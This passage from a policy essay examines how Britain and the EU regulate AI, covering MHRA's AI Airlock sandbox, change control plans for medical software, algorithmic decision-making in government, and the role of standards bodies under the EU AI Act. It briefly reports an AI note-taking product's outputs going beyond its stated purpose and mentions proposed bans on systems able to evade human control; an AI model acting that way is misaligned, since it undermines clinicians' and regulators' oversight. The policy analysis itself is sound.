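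A predetermined change control plan can connect these checks. Before approval, the company and the assessor agree which changes the company may make, which tests each change must pass and when to return to the old version. This is planned adaptive regulation for a single product. In the example, the plan would have stopped the update if it required a minimum result for every scanner type, but not if it set only an overall target.

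### What MHRA learned from real products

MHRA tested this approach in the AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox for AI medical devices, which began in April 2024. It chose seven products from 51 applications for the second phase (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026). One was PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses tissue images much like the software in the example. Its maker, Panakeia, compared version 1.0 with version 1.1, which had better data and performed better but kept the same purpose and risk class. Panakeia concluded that current rules could in principle cover the update, but that companies needed clearer guidance on when a change like this is significant.

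Another product, TORTUS, shows that a rigorous pre-market test can still test for the wrong thing. The software writes notes from conversations between doctors and patients. One of its safeguards, designed to resist manipulation, kept it within its stated purpose in simulated tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. About 39% of real notes showed possible signs of the software going beyond that purpose when no safeguards were active, compared with 20% when they were.

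Participants in an Airlock workshop pointed out that people may also check software less carefully as it becomes more reliable, so the few remaining errors are more likely to get through. This fits the trust in devices that clinicians described in 2023, and it's a good reason not to treat a doctor's approval as a permanent safeguard.

According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies ran all the tests and analysed the results themselves, so their figures deserve some caution. The sandbox has so far produced more insight than rules, and participants' most consistent request was for MHRA to turn the lessons into clearer guidance.

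### New rules in Britain and the EU

Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their devices after sale. MHRA acknowledged that these rules assume performance changes in distinct, detectable steps, while some AI systems drift gradually. In May 2026 it opened a call for evidence on draft regulations for the period before sale, according to Abreo's *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations* (2026). The draft would give change control plans a legal basis and add explicit cybersecurity duties, as Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* explains. But the plans would be available only for products that need an outside assessor. PANProfiler doesn't need one, so Panakeia wouldn't be able to use a plan for the kind of update it tested.

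MHRA had also set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability* (2026), 73% of the 761 responses to its call for evidence disagreed that the current framework was sufficient. People who are content with the rules may have been less likely to respond, but the Commission reached a similar conclusion. In September 2026 it recommended continuous monitoring, public information on the safety of each device and stronger enforcement powers, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also proposed staged authorisation, in which a new model starts under close supervision and is given wider permission as it is shown to work well.

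Staged authorisation, like the adaptive pathways for medicines, protects patients only if the evidence arrives and the regulator is willing to stop a product that hospitals already rely on. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Applications opened at the same time for a third phase of the Airlock, which will focus on monitoring and managing devices after approval.

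MHRA also plans to rely more on approvals by trusted foreign regulators, including the American one, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). This would avoid repeating work. But a foreign approval provides little evidence of how software performs with British scanners and patients, so monitoring in Britain would have to provide it.

The European Commission proposed its own revision of the medical device rules in December 2025. It would move some lower-impact software into lower risk classes, while software whose errors could directly cause death or irreversible harm would stay in the higher ones. Manufacturers would have to design for cybersecurity and report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities within 30 days, according to Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity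 rules* (2026). The reports would go to response teams, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the medical devices database. This would bring the rules for medical devices closer to the Cyber Resilience Act, but the deadline would be much longer than that Act's, which requires a first warning within 24 hours for products such as cameras.

### Which gaps have closed

None of the main gaps that REG-MEDTECH named has fully closed. Cybersecurity and software updates have progressed the most, because legislators now have specific text on both. Risk classification is also progressing, since the British draft has rules that expressly cover software, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*.

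Data quality is still a serious problem. Four years after the white paper, participants in an Airlock workshop ranked data quality and completeness as the most important source of inconsistent performance. Panakeia proposed a framework for a national reference dataset that assessors could use to test products independently, but it remains unclear who would own and maintain it. *Regulatory round up April 2026* (2026), from the industry association ABHI, reported a high volume of new and draft standards for software and AI, among other devices. These standards are useful, but a small company would still need access to representative data to meet a standard that requires it.

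Liability also remains unsettled. The National Commission made responsibility across the whole health system one of its main themes, but accepting its recommendations doesn't settle who pays when an update injures a patient. Old hospital equipment is mostly a funding problem, and device regulation can't provide the money.

Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the necessary scale. Clinicians at the 2023 workshop already had no time to report faulty devices, so continuous monitoring will need either more staff time or systems that collect most of the evidence automatically.

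## What does her work imply for governing AI in Britain and internationally?

Like hospitals, other public bodies rely on software they can't easily check. In *Administration by Algorithm*, Veale and Brass (2019) examined what happens when governments build machine learning models from their own records and use them in everyday decisions, such as which benefit claims to investigate. These models find patterns in past data instead of following rules that a person wrote. They asked whether using them simply continued the move to online services or posed new problems for public managers. They studied the question at every level, from central government to the "street-level" officials who deal with the public.

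### Systems that decide and systems that advise

Their chapter distinguishes automation from augmentation. An automation system takes over a routine task with a fairly clear right answer, such as sending a letter to the correct department, so an agency can handle more work at lower cost. An augmentation system helps an official make a harder judgement, for instance by estimating which children are at risk of abuse.

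With automation, discretion moves from the official to whoever configures the system. A clerk who applies a bad rule may notice an odd case and ask a colleague, but software applies the rule to every case until someone complains. With augmentation, the official keeps the responsibility but may not have the time, information or confidence to reject the computer's recommendation.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how badly augmentation can go. The tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and one risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that nobody told them why a particular application had scored high. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the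 affair in January 2021. Harsh repayment rules caused much of the harm, so better software alone wouldn't have prevented it.

Even when a model is accurate, managers have to decide which kind of equality they owe the people it assesses, because a data scientist's calculations can't settle that. Suppose a benefits agency receives 8,000 claims from group A, of which 5% are fraudulent, and 2,000 from group B, of which 10% are. Its model catches 80% of the fraud in each group and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants in each, so honest people face the same risk in either group. But the agency investigates 12.5% of group B and under 9% of group A. To equalise those rates, it would have to investigate more honest people in group A or let more fraud through in group B. The 10% fraud figure might also be misleading if past investigators looked harder at group B.

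The technology discussed in the chapter is now dated. A typical model in 2019 produced a score or a category, whereas AI agents can now carry out much of a task themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI reported that staff in two recent British government pilots used AI to find and address 1,352 security vulnerabilities across 18 departments (Narayan, 2026).

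Agents also make it harder to distinguish systems that augment officials' work from systems that automate it. If an agent reads a claim, checks the records and drafts a decision for an official to approve, the arrangement formally counts as augmentation. But an official who approves 200 drafts in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is close to automation.

The questions about management have lasted better. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" doesn't amount to meaningful involvement (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Veale and Brass's concerns about the skills, capacities and processes of government suggest that officials also need the time to check a case, the information to judge it and the authority to overrule the system, and that somebody has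 to measure how often that happens.

A regulator that checks AI products one at a time would probably miss risks that arise only when many people use the same system. In *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), Victor Galaz and many co-authors, including Brass, reviewed AI in farming, forestry and the extraction of marine resources and identified four kinds of systemic risk: biased systems that allocate resources unfairly, unequal access to the benefits, failures that spread from one system to others, and efficiency gains that reduce resilience. If thousands of farms took planting advice from the same model, for instance, one error could damage a region's harvest even though each farmer had made a reasonable purchase.

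### Shared principles, separate regulators

Britain has mostly left AI to its existing regulators. Its white paper of 29 March 2023 promised a "proportionate and pro-innovation regulatory framework", as Roberts, Babuta and colleagues noted in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023). The government set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It asked regulators to apply these principles in their own fields but gave them no new legal powers to do so. It also consulted on how far different kinds of regulatory sandbox would support innovation.

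Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told a UK parliamentary committee that he saw the choice as between existing regulators and "setting up something new", rather than between sector-specific and cross-sector rules. This correction is helpful because some existing regulators already work across the economy. A recruitment tool, for example, can concern both the data protection and equality regulators.

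Technical standards are supposed to keep the arrangement coherent. The white paper proposed introducing them in layers, starting with general standards on matters like risk management, then standards on specific issues such as bias, and then standards for particular sectors. The AI Standards Hub, which the Turing Institute runs with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, helps organisations find and use standards. In *AI Standards Hub research update*, Thomas described a project on how standards could help regulators interpret the principles and write guidance.

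Brass doesn't seem to have published a view on the white paper or on the committees that write AI standards, so the applications of her work in the rest of this section are inferences. One inference is that regulators who recommend an AI standard should also record who follows it and whether it works, which hardly anyone did for IoT standards.

Limited funding makes this harder. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities relating to AI, and a hearing in February 2026 identified a lack of resources as a major obstacle, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A regulator with few AI specialists will be tempted to adopt whatever a standards committee produces, and will also be the least able to notice the committee's mistakes.

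### Parliament's committee asks for an AI law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, thinks this system leaves too many gaps. After receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions, it described the law as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, the legal scholar who has criticised the European standards process. She also co-edited the book that contains Veale and Brass's chapter, so the committee's conclusions are not wholly independent support for her criticism or for the chapter.

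The committee found that AI developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, although those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. Small IoT firms faced a similar problem when they had to negotiate security with larger companies. A council that buys an AI system can't inspect how the developer trained it. A good standard would at least give the council something specific to demand in the contract, but that wouldn't help if every supplier refused.

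The committee's plan would impose heavier duties on riskier systems and require some to get approval before release. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee wanted broad principles in the Act and the detail in codes of practice, which a regulator can update faster than Parliament can pass a law. The plan would also ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control.

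The codes would suit planned adaptive regulation. They also have an advantage over standards because a statutory regulator would write them and be accountable for them.

Ministers haven't accepted the case for a law so far. In a letter to another committee in September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027, covering human oversight, transparency and incident reporting, independent evaluation,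 and the direction of AI towards beneficial uses. He accepted that some safeguards might have to start sooner.

Britain could begin collecting incident reports without an international agreement, though one makes sense for models that companies sell everywhere. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services like energy and water, could help operators identify and report near misses involving AI. Such reporting would be the nearest British equivalent to Brass and Sowell's knowledge-sharing interface if the reports also reached the people who revise the rules.

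Britain already has unusual expertise in its AI Security Institute, where more than 100 technical specialists test advanced models, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily. Narayan said that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep its access to models before release. Access that a company can withdraw isn't a secure basis for regulation, especially if the company is most likely to withdraw it when the test results are bad.

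The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states the government's core principle that humans always retain control over AI systems. Almost everyone can agree to that, but it is hard to apply when an inspector has to decide whether an official with two minutes per case is in control. Standards committees now do much of the work of defining terms such as "control".

### Who writes the AI standards

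The main international committee on AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and IEC created in 2017. Experts prepare drafts in working groups, and national standards bodies, including BSI, vote on them. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Each country has one vote, but in practice a country with 50 experts available to write and revise drafts has far more influence than one that only votes at the end.

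SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI through policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews, and an independent auditor can certify the result. But its requirements apply to the organisation's procedures rather than the performance of any model. The benefits agency in the earlier example could be certified even if its model treated one group worse, as long as the agency had followed its procedures.

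The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. It can adopt international standards, but it also writes its own where the international ones don't match EU law. For instance, a standard that helps a company manage risks to its business may not protect the people its AI system rejects.

### The EU's AI Act waits for its standards

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives JTC 21's work legal weight. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess claims for public benefits. Developers must manage risks, use suitable data, examine it for possible bias and make human oversight possible. The Act doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable or how accurate a system must be. Harmonised standards are meant to supply these details, and developers who follow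 them get the usual presumption of compliance.

The standard matters even more for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, because their developers need an outside assessor unless they apply harmonised standards in full. The Cyber Resilience Act treats security cameras similarly. Most other developers of stand-alone high-risk systems can assess themselves whether or not they apply these standards.

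In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, but the committee missed that date. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the late drafts, partly by letting a standard skip the final vote if it had already passed an earlier one. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, largely because companies still had no standards to follow. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws cover.

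So a committee's timetable ended up delaying the law. Elected politicians approved the delay, but they had little choice once they had designed a law that companies would struggle to follow without the standards. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate, though it would need the staff to do so.

The EU moved faster on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Independent experts drafted a code of practice between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Until harmonised standards exist, developers can use the code to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

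### Should standards bodies have this much power?

The best reason to delegate is expertise, since few legislators could specify how to test whether a model still works when its input data change, and any test written into law would soon be out of date. Auditors also need definite criteria to audit against. In July 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argued that regulation and technical standards would help turn AI assurance into a profession, according to MLex's *Regulation, standards to drive professionalization in AI assurance, institute says* (2025). The institute wanted standards bodies to write both broad standards and ones for particular systems and sectors.

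Standards also work across borders. A British company that sells the same recruitment tool in 30 countries would rather test it once than separately for each one. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist. Britain sells to the EU but no longer votes on its laws, and standards help it keep some influence there because BSI is still a member of CEN and CENELEC.

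Slowness is a more serious objection to formal standards for some subjects than for others. Definitions and management procedures can last for years, but tests of AI agents may be obsolete within months, so a committee that needs three years shouldn't write them. Companies already write specifications where formal standards are missing, much as they did in IoT security. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. Its first version had no standard way to authorise a remote connection, and its developers added one about four months later. A formal committee would probably have insisted on authorisation from the start, but it might not have published the specification until 2027.

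Industry dominance is harder to fix. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies, and only about a tenth from civil society. A headcount doesn't prove that companies got their way, but the imbalance matters more for AI standards than for plug standards. Public money for civil society experts would help, though it would hardly match the resources of a large company's full-time standards team.

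The objection about value judgements is the strongest, and making committees more balanced wouldn't fully answer it. In the benefits example, a committee is well placed to define the error rates, say how large a test sample must be and require the agency to publish results for each group. It has no special authority to decide how many honest people the agency may investigate to catch one more fraud. A minister or regulator should set that limit in public, after hearing from the people affected, and a court should be able to review it. The standard would then specify how to measure whether the agency had stayed within the limit.

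This division is less clear in practice, because choosing what to measure already favours some outcomes. If the standard requires only an overall accuracy figure, nobody will see the difference between the groups. Regulators therefore need their own experts on the committee, and the public needs to be able to read what it decides. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about toy safety standards that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

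Regulators would also have to find out what happens after a standard is published, which counting certificates would not show. If the benefits agency reported which standard it followed, how often officials overruled the model and how many accusations based on it failed on appeal, a regulator could compare the agency with others that used a different standard or none.
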